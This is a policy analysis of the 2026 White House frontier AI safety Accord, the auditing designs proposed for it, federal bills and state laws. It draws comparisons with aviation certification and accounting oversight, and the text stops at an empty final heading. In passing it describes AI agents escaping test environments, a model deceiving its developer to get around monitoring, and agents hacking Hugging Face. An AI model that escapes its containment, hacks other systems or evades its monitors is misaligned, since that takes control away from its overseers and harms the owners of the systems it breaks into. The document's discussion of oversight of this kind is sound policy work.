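President Trump signed the Accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page Accord calls for four layers of control, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each. On December 3, the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates for the four layers, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

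| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timetable by December 31; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal review team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
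| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Under the Accord, companies "should" set up these layers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* overstates this by calling it a mandate. Trump called the document "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that ignored it would face no penalty. The Accord gives the government no right to review audits and companies no duty to publish them. In that respect it is weaker than the voluntary commitments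 of July 2023, in which companies promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations.

The external auditor also has a narrower task than testing a model, which is to check whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company requires its monitoring software to raise an alarm within ten minutes if an AI agent leaves its test environment. An auditor could stage 50 escapes, find that the software caught all of them in time, and write a favourable report. But ten minutes might be far too long, given what an agent can do to someone else's network in that time. The Accord leaves the company to judge whether the limit is short enough and to decide what to do about a bad result.

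Some of the signatories treat the Accord as temporary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees, and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers would reduce the harm.

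### The task force and its deadlines

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of three vice chairs. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). So far, the task force has taken the milder step of getting the companies to name dates.

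Ferguson's agency, the FTC, could give the Accord some legal force. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. It could do the same to a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a developer that hired a lenient auditor, because the Accord does not define independence. It's also unclear whether the administration wants the FTC involved. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

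An auditor hired on December 31 will start a month before the minimum standards are due, and may have little to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by January 31, the same day as the deadline for the standards, and auditors have no deadline for reporting, so the committees may meet before anyone has finished an audit. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also describes a weaker commitment to the meetings than to the standards, because the companies "committed" to the standards but "will aim" to hold the meetings.

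Still, the deadlines make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. From January, a reporter or a member of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor is allowed to see.

### Why use private auditors?

Much of the expertise is already in the private sector, and the government would struggle to hire it. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. A private auditor can pay more, charge the developer for it, and expand without waiting for Congress to fund it. Any of the six signatories could afford to spend as much on audits as CAISI's entire annual budget of about $10 million.

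Trump defended self-policing by saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The difficulty is real, but it is a better argument for specialist auditors than for leaving companies alone, because companies also find it harder to notice their own mistakes in a complicated system.

Accountants have started to adapt their methods to AI. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC recently announced a joint service. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a firm's data controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeated testing suits products that keep changing after launch.

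Private auditors are also harder for politicians to silence. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. They could not have given that instruction to a private firm, although a developer could have used a confidentiality clause to stop the firm from publishing.

### What could go wrong with them?

An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The developer can also make a favourable report more likely by choosing a firm known for mild reports, limiting what the auditor examines, or hiring the firm that helped design the controls. Desai warns about the last two practices and adds that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but her examples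 are realistic.

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make outside evaluation credible. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, no payment that depends on their findings, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They also want evaluators to get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, speak directly to its board, and publish their findings after a time-limited check for secrets.

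The Accord meets the board condition because external auditors report to the board committee. It does not address the other conditions, so a company could satisfy its wording with an auditor that had a large consulting contract, only a week of access and a strict non-disclosure agreement. Many of the letter's signatories work for evaluation organisations that would get more business if developers took their advice, though a ban on other work for developers would also cost some of them money.

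There is no common standard for an audit either, so two developers could both announce a successful audit after very different amounts of scrutiny. The letter points to AEF-1, a set of terms for outside evaluations that a few organisations have begun to use, but says far more work is needed. The problem will become more pressing in 2028, when Illinois starts to require annual independent audits of large developers.

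Private auditors also lack the classified knowledge of hacking and nuclear weapons that some government testers have. Some could get security clearances, but a government agency would have to sponsor them and decide what to share. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) cites the government's expertise and sensitive data as a reason for it to test the most advanced models. Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, wants those tests to be compulsory before release and wants companies and qualified private evaluators to do the rest of the testing. The requirement would probably burden developers with stronger models more than it would burden Microsoft, but Microsoft also sells other developers' models, so delays would affect it too.

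### Aviation: delegation to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It has delegated such work for decades because it could never employ enough engineers to examine every part. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Pilot training and near-miss reporting are part of the reason, but the record shows that flying can be very safe even when the regulator delegates much of the checking.

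The Boeing 737 MAX showed how government oversight can fail. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. During development, Boeing had made the software about four times as powerful as it first planned. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change and allowed Boeing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

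An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work for the agency. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress then passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each employee who does this work at makers of large airliners, and that penalises managers who interfere with these employees.

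The Accord's internal review teams are the closest equivalent in AI, since they would also be checking their own employer's product. No law protects them in the same way, and they have no public standard to apply. Under FAA guidance, a failure likely to destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so a Boeing engineer knows what to demonstrate. Nobody has set a comparable limit on how often an AI agent may break out of a test environment.

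A regulator that delegates still has to know which parts of a product are new and dangerous enough that it should examine them itself. In aviation, that meant following a design closely enough to learn that MCAS had changed. In AI, it would mean employing people who understand how a model was trained and what its developer changed after the last test. A few such people could supervise many private testers, but only if developers had to report important changes to them.

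### Accounting: auditors the company pays

Audits of public companies are more like the Accord's external layer. Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges must hire an outside accounting firm to check their financial statements. Until 2002, auditors largely supervised themselves. That changed after the energy company Enron collapsed, having hidden enormous debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to expose. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

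Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but an independent board committee must hire and supervise them. The Accord's board committee is similar, except that the companies have not promised to let it choose the auditor. The Act also banned auditors from providing most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB.

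PCAOB inspectors review a sample of finished audits, every year at the largest firms. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, the figure is high for a profession with detailed rules, trained staff and more than 20 years of inspections. AI auditors don't yet have such rules or staff, and nobody inspects their work.

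Oversight on this scale is expensive. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, around 40 times CAISI's, and most of it was paid by the companies being audited. An AI equivalent could be much smaller, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and many thousands of public companies. It would still need inspectors who could tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one, and it would have to hire them from the same job market as the evaluators.

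### Designs between the two

The government could use private auditors without leaving everything to the companies. The designs in this table can be combined.

| Design | Who picks and pays the auditor | What public staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited evaluators | The developer, from an approved list | Set qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest, and remove bad firms |
| Assigned auditors | A public body picks; developers pay into a common fund | Match auditors to developers, set fees and settle disputes about access |
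| Spot checks | The developer | Repeat part of some audits and compare the results |

Accreditation is the easiest option to start. NIST already accredits private laboratories in other fields and could publish criteria for AI evaluators. Accreditation would keep out firms with no relevant skill or an obvious conflict of interest, but it would do little about an auditor's incentive to please a client it wants to keep. Arthur Andersen had that incentive when it audited Enron, even though it was a fully qualified accounting firm.

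Assigning auditors deals with that problem directly, and there is unusually good evidence for it from outside AI. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within a pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

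The experiment changed several things at once, so the assignment of auditors alone may not explain the result. Auditing AI would also be harder, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive, while a technician who measures a chimney's smoke on two consecutive days can expect similar answers. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some of their staff may hope to work for one. A public body assigning auditors would have to let developers object to real conflicts of interest without allowing them to reject every strict firm.

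Spot checks are simpler to run. Suppose the six signatories each commission four audits a year, and the government repeats six of the 24 at random. Each audit then has a 25% chance of being repeated. If an auditor hides a serious problem in four audits, the chance that the government repeats at least one of them is about 68%. But if government testers find a hidden problem only half the time, the chance of catching the auditor falls to about 41%. Hiring better testers could therefore deter as much misconduct as doing more checks.

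If five people spent four weeks on each recheck, six rechecks a year would take 120 weeks of work, or between two and three full-time jobs. At $250,000 per job, that would cost well under $1 million a year, plus computing. The government would have to keep secret which audits it planned to recheck. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

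Spot checks would also let specialists with security clearances repeat an auditor's hacking tests, adding classified techniques that private auditors lack. These specialists might come from the federally funded research centres that already work for the Defense Department. The Energy Department's laboratories would still have to do the nuclear testing themselves.

CAISI could try this soon without new powers. It has testing agreements with four of the six signatories, or their AI divisions, which could be extended to let it repeat part of an audit. Meta and Nvidia had no such agreements in May, so CAISI would first have to persuade them to sign. The companies could also write spot checks into the minimum standards due on January 31. A developer with something to hide would be the least likely to agree to either option.

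## What roles would bills in Congress create?

Without a new law, the government may be unable to test a model if its developer refuses to cooperate. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that dozens of AI bills are before Congress. None of the main testing proposals had become law by early December 2026. These proposals would assign testing to the NSA, the Energy Department, or private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Some would give officials access to a model but no say over its release, while others would let them block the release.

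### Why supporters want a statute

The simplest argument for legislation is that a law can compel access. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations, and they cited the summer's incidents with AI agents. These groups campaign for regulation, but voluntary testing does have gaps. In May, for example, CAISI had no testing agreement with Meta.

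A law could also make the government more predictable. Five Democratic senators complained in a letter about the administration's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI and its unclear standards for national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Anthropic had asked for a statute after the Commerce Department made it withdraw Fable.

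A statute can authorise staff and let an agency charge fees, though Congress usually has to approve the rest of the funding every year. Unlike Biden's reporting rule, a statute also stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. A later president could still leave posts empty or decline to use optional powers, so a law may constrain developers more than the officials who oversee them.

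### Senator Warner's two bills

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. The bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST.

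The NSA could not hold the model back or order the developer to fix it. It would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, calls this arrangement a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. Having the weights would allow the agency to run deeper tests but would also make it a more attractive target for foreign spies.

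Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board. Developers would have to provide access at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if a threat was imminent.

On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The attempt did not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. An ordinary vote would take Senate time, and Warner would usually need 60 senators to end debate.

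Cruz does want federal AI rules, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that his main aim is to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a broader bill that might have met that aim. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled by the day Cruz objected.

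### Hawley and Blumenthal's Energy Department programme

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in September 2025 that the Energy Department test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Developers whose models exceeded a computing threshold would have to take part. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports that the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and that companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

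The Department of Energy already has nuclear specialists and secure laboratories, but 90 days is very little time to build a programme that also covers hacking, biology and loss of control. Biden's 2024 memorandum allowed 120 days for the earliest of its new testing capabilities.

The size of the fine matters because a launch can be worth a lot of money. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum fine would be more than a fifth of that, while Warner's July minimum would be about 2%. Some companies might be willing to pay the smaller fine to launch on time.

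Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day they introduced it. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed his June executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names four other sponsors, two from each party. The draft would have made CAISI permanent and let it license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing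 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, companies would have had to report accidents to CAISI and publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model.

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, to license the private organisations. The bill does not mention CAISI, so the department could end up with a regulator and a separate testing centre but no rule about how they work together. An amendment drafted in June for the House Science Committee (2026) would create a similar centre by law, and the two measures could complement each other if Congress passed both.

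The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size. Each group in this table also has the duties in the rows above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
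| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed organisation that reports on the company's precautions at least every six months |

The licensed organisation would have to decide whether the company followed its own precautions and whether they were good enough, a judgment the White House Accord leaves to the company. It would also assess models used only inside the company, which the June executive order largely does not cover. The government would not have to test anything itself, but the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

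Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $2 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were higher than that. A popular product could easily pass while exposing people who never use it to serious danger.

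### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the act a "visibility bill at heart" but says it includes strong enforcement powers. A company that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

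The secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent to wait, the order could come first. The developer would have 10 days after being served to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last no more than 45 days from service. To continue the ban, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed based on new findings.

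A developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until the order was final, judges could hear only constitutional challenges to the law or to the secretary's authority under it. Commerce's controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so under this bill the department could impose and lift a similar ban before any court considered the evidence. Developers would still gain deadlines and a right to see the information behind an order, neither of which Anthropic had in June. Congress would also hear about each order within three days.

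The bill would make this the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future commerce secretary might still be able to use export controls as Commerce did in June by giving the reason cited in the letter to Anthropic, which was the risk of foreign military intelligence services using its models.

A licensed organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary "may" then issue an order but would not have to. The under secretary, who would presumably know the technical evidence better, could advise the secretary but could not require an order.

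### Anthropic's draft and Kennedy's shutdown bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before a judge reviewed their decision, so Anthropic's draft would give developers much more protection against a mistaken or political order. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day if necessary, but officials would have to explain a complicated technical danger quickly and persuasively.

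Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after losing two models in June, but it would also have been writing rules for itself. Its draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, which would have made it easier for a developer to hire a lenient one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage on state laws.

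Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a separate bill about shutting AI down. Someone has to recognise a danger before using a shutdown power, so the bill would work best alongside one of the testing bills.

### The proposals of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals that existed by December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wrote the SAFE draft. They had published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

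All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A formal system would at least apply to every covered developer, whereas in June officials chose which companies to pressure.

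| Proposal | Responsible body | Models covered | Testing | Power to block a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's two bills | NSA and a NIST risk board (July); AI Safety Board (September) | Defined by capability (July) | Compulsory access 21 days (July) or 45 days (September) before release; NSA tests under the July bill | None in the July bill | July bill introduced; September bill blocked by Cruz |
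| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Above a computing threshold | Compulsory, in a department programme | Daily fines for noncompliance | Referred to committee in 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Frontier models | Compulsory audits by licensed private organisations | Came later, in the FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New Commerce under secretary | Above 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory assessments of very large developers by licensed private organisations | Emergency orders | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
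| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce regulator | Advanced models | Evaluations under the regulator's system | Yes | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Advanced models | Evaluations under the regulator's system | Yes, since release needs approval | Introduced |

The three newest proposals would all rely on a civilian department, although the June executive order gave the leading technical role to the NSA. Commerce already has the testing agreements, but it also replaced CAISI's director within days. The July FRONTIER text would not prevent another such replacement, because the commerce secretary could choose the under secretary without Senate approval.

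### How much would testing delay a release?

A mandatory test could use up much of a leading model's short head start over its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Under Warner's July bill, the company would have had to give the model to the NSA by August 13, six days after saying it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Under his September bill, the deadline would have been July 20, the same month OpenAI paused part of the model's training. The company would probably have had to submit an unfinished version or delay the launch.

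A developer can do its own safety tests and write its launch documents during the 45 days of government access, so the access need not delay the launch by the full 45 days.

The July FRONTIER text sets no fixed waiting period before a model's release. A developer could publish its report on the day it released a model, and the licensed organisation would review the company on its own schedule. Ordinary releases would therefore face little delay. However, unless the organisation was already following the model closely during development, it might find a serious problem only after the public had the model.

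### Who would keep the evaluators honest?

A regulator can start to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. This could happen under the FRONTIER Act because very large developers would hire the organisations that assess them. To limit the risk, the bill would require these organisations to show their independence from the industry when they apply for a licence. Their reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of an organisation that approved inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

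Another provision weakens these incentives. Licensed organisations would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Investors can sue an accounting firm over a bad audit, which gives the firm a reason to be careful. Some immunity may be necessary, because few organisations would take the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. Congress could instead cap the damages.

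Government testers under the Warner and Hawley–Blumenthal bills would not depend on fees from developers, though their agencies also want to use the companies' models. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how independent the private evaluators are. A similar review of the NSA's tests would be just as useful.

### Will the thresholds become obsolete?

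Computing thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. The July FRONTIER text requires a review every two years but allows the under secretary only to raise the threshold. If the computing needed to train a model with a dangerous skill halved every year, a model that first took 10²⁶ operations would take a quarter of that two years later. It would then fall outside the law, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

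Warner's July bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so it would still cover a more efficient model. But a developer may not know what a model can do until somebody has tested it. A bill could combine the two approaches by using the amount of computing to decide which models need a quick test, and the results of that test to decide which need a thorough one. The regulator would also need the power to add a model that proved dangerous despite using a modest amount of computing.

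### What would smaller developers have to pay?

Industry critics of the Great American AI Act objected to its audits and data-sharing requirements. The costs of meeting such requirements burden small companies most, because they have fewer sales to spread them over. The FRONTIER Act would require only the largest developers to undergo the licensed assessments, and developers below the middle tier would not have to undergo an annual audit or publish a framework.

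The revenue tests create a loophole. A company could spend $2 billion on a powerful model for its own use and, if it had no sales, remain in the lowest tier, even though its model might be as dangerous as one from OpenAI. Spending alone would be a better test for such a company.

The lowest tier may also cover some very small firms. The bill counts the computing used for a model's original training and for any later changes, so a startup that fine-tunes a large downloaded model might count as a frontier developer. It could then face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a report. A clearer definition would fix this without exempting anyone who makes a model substantially more dangerous.

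Under the July text, the regulator could charge large developers only for the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the experts who license evaluators, read their reports and check whether an emergency is real.

### What the November election changes

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, as Reuters reported, and will have more influence over which bills get hearings and votes. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, has already published a plan with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

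The June draft and the September Senate draft would have overridden state laws in return for federal rules, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change may please Democrats but give Cruz and many technology companies less reason to support a bill.

Trump can veto any bill that passes, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. The MONITOR Act seems the most likely to be vetoed, because it would create the licensing requirement that he expressly disclaimed in his June order. A law that guaranteed the government access to models but left release decisions to companies would be closer to his stated policy, although it would still make a voluntary system compulsory.

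Even if Congress passed a bill quickly, evaluations could take a long time to begin. If Congress had enacted the July FRONTIER text on April 1, 2027, the under secretary would have had until September 28 to write the main rules. The largest developers could then have waited a year after the first licence before hiring an evaluator, probably until late 2028. The secretary could have blocked models immediately, well before the assessments meant to inform those decisions were available.

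## What can states require, and can Washington stop them?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws of the kind Congress is still debating. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but no state tests the models itself. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to fight state AI laws, but he cannot cancel them on his own. His administration's best-known court challenge concerns a Colorado law about discrimination, which has little to do with safety testing.

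### What the three laws require

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025. The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold President Biden had used two years earlier. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

Each of these large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how it recognises a model that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models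 imposes no comparable duty.

Under California's SB 53, a developer sets its own limits on acceptable danger in a safety framework, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks them. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a strict one. The law partly offsets this by requiring developers to publish their frameworks, so customers and journalists can compare them, and by forbidding misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

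SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 sets the same thresholds of casualties and damage for a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July.

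Nobody was reported injured when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report the hack to California unless the agents had also deceived the company in a way that met the last part of the definition. State officials who rely on these reports could easily fail to learn about the near misses that testers would most want to know about.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version on March 27, 2026. The revision made the act similar to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

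Unlike California, New York has also created a specialised regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has broad powers to write and enforce rules for developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay fees to cover its costs (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). Registration has already opened (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

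Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law goes significantly further than California's and New York's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Akerman, California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer is following its own framework.

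| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
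| Who enforces | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can also sue | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These states have mainly taken on enforcement, one of the four jobs in AI testing. Developers still write the standards, run the tests or hire someone to run them, and decide whether to release the model. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company kept its promises, but the state will not rule on whether a model is safe enough. New York's office comes closest to testing. According to Government Technology, the office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, but it could do that from company documents without running a model.

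### When a federal standard counts in California

SB 53 lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and the state will treat it as having met California's. This applies only to incident reporting, so the developer must still publish a framework and a report on each new model.

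The federal document doesn't have to be compulsory. If NIST published voluntary guidance on reporting AI incidents and California designated it, a developer that chose this route and then ignored the guidance would be breaking California law, even though no federal agency could punish it. The unpublished framework that the White House completed in August probably wouldn't qualify, because press accounts describe early access to models but mention no rules for reporting incidents. The 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act might well qualify if Congress passed the act.

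SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements count as contracts for this purpose. If they do, a company whose agreement required it to keep a test result secret could probably leave that result out of its public report. Companies can already redact details that would threaten national security.

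### Florida asks a judge to stop new models

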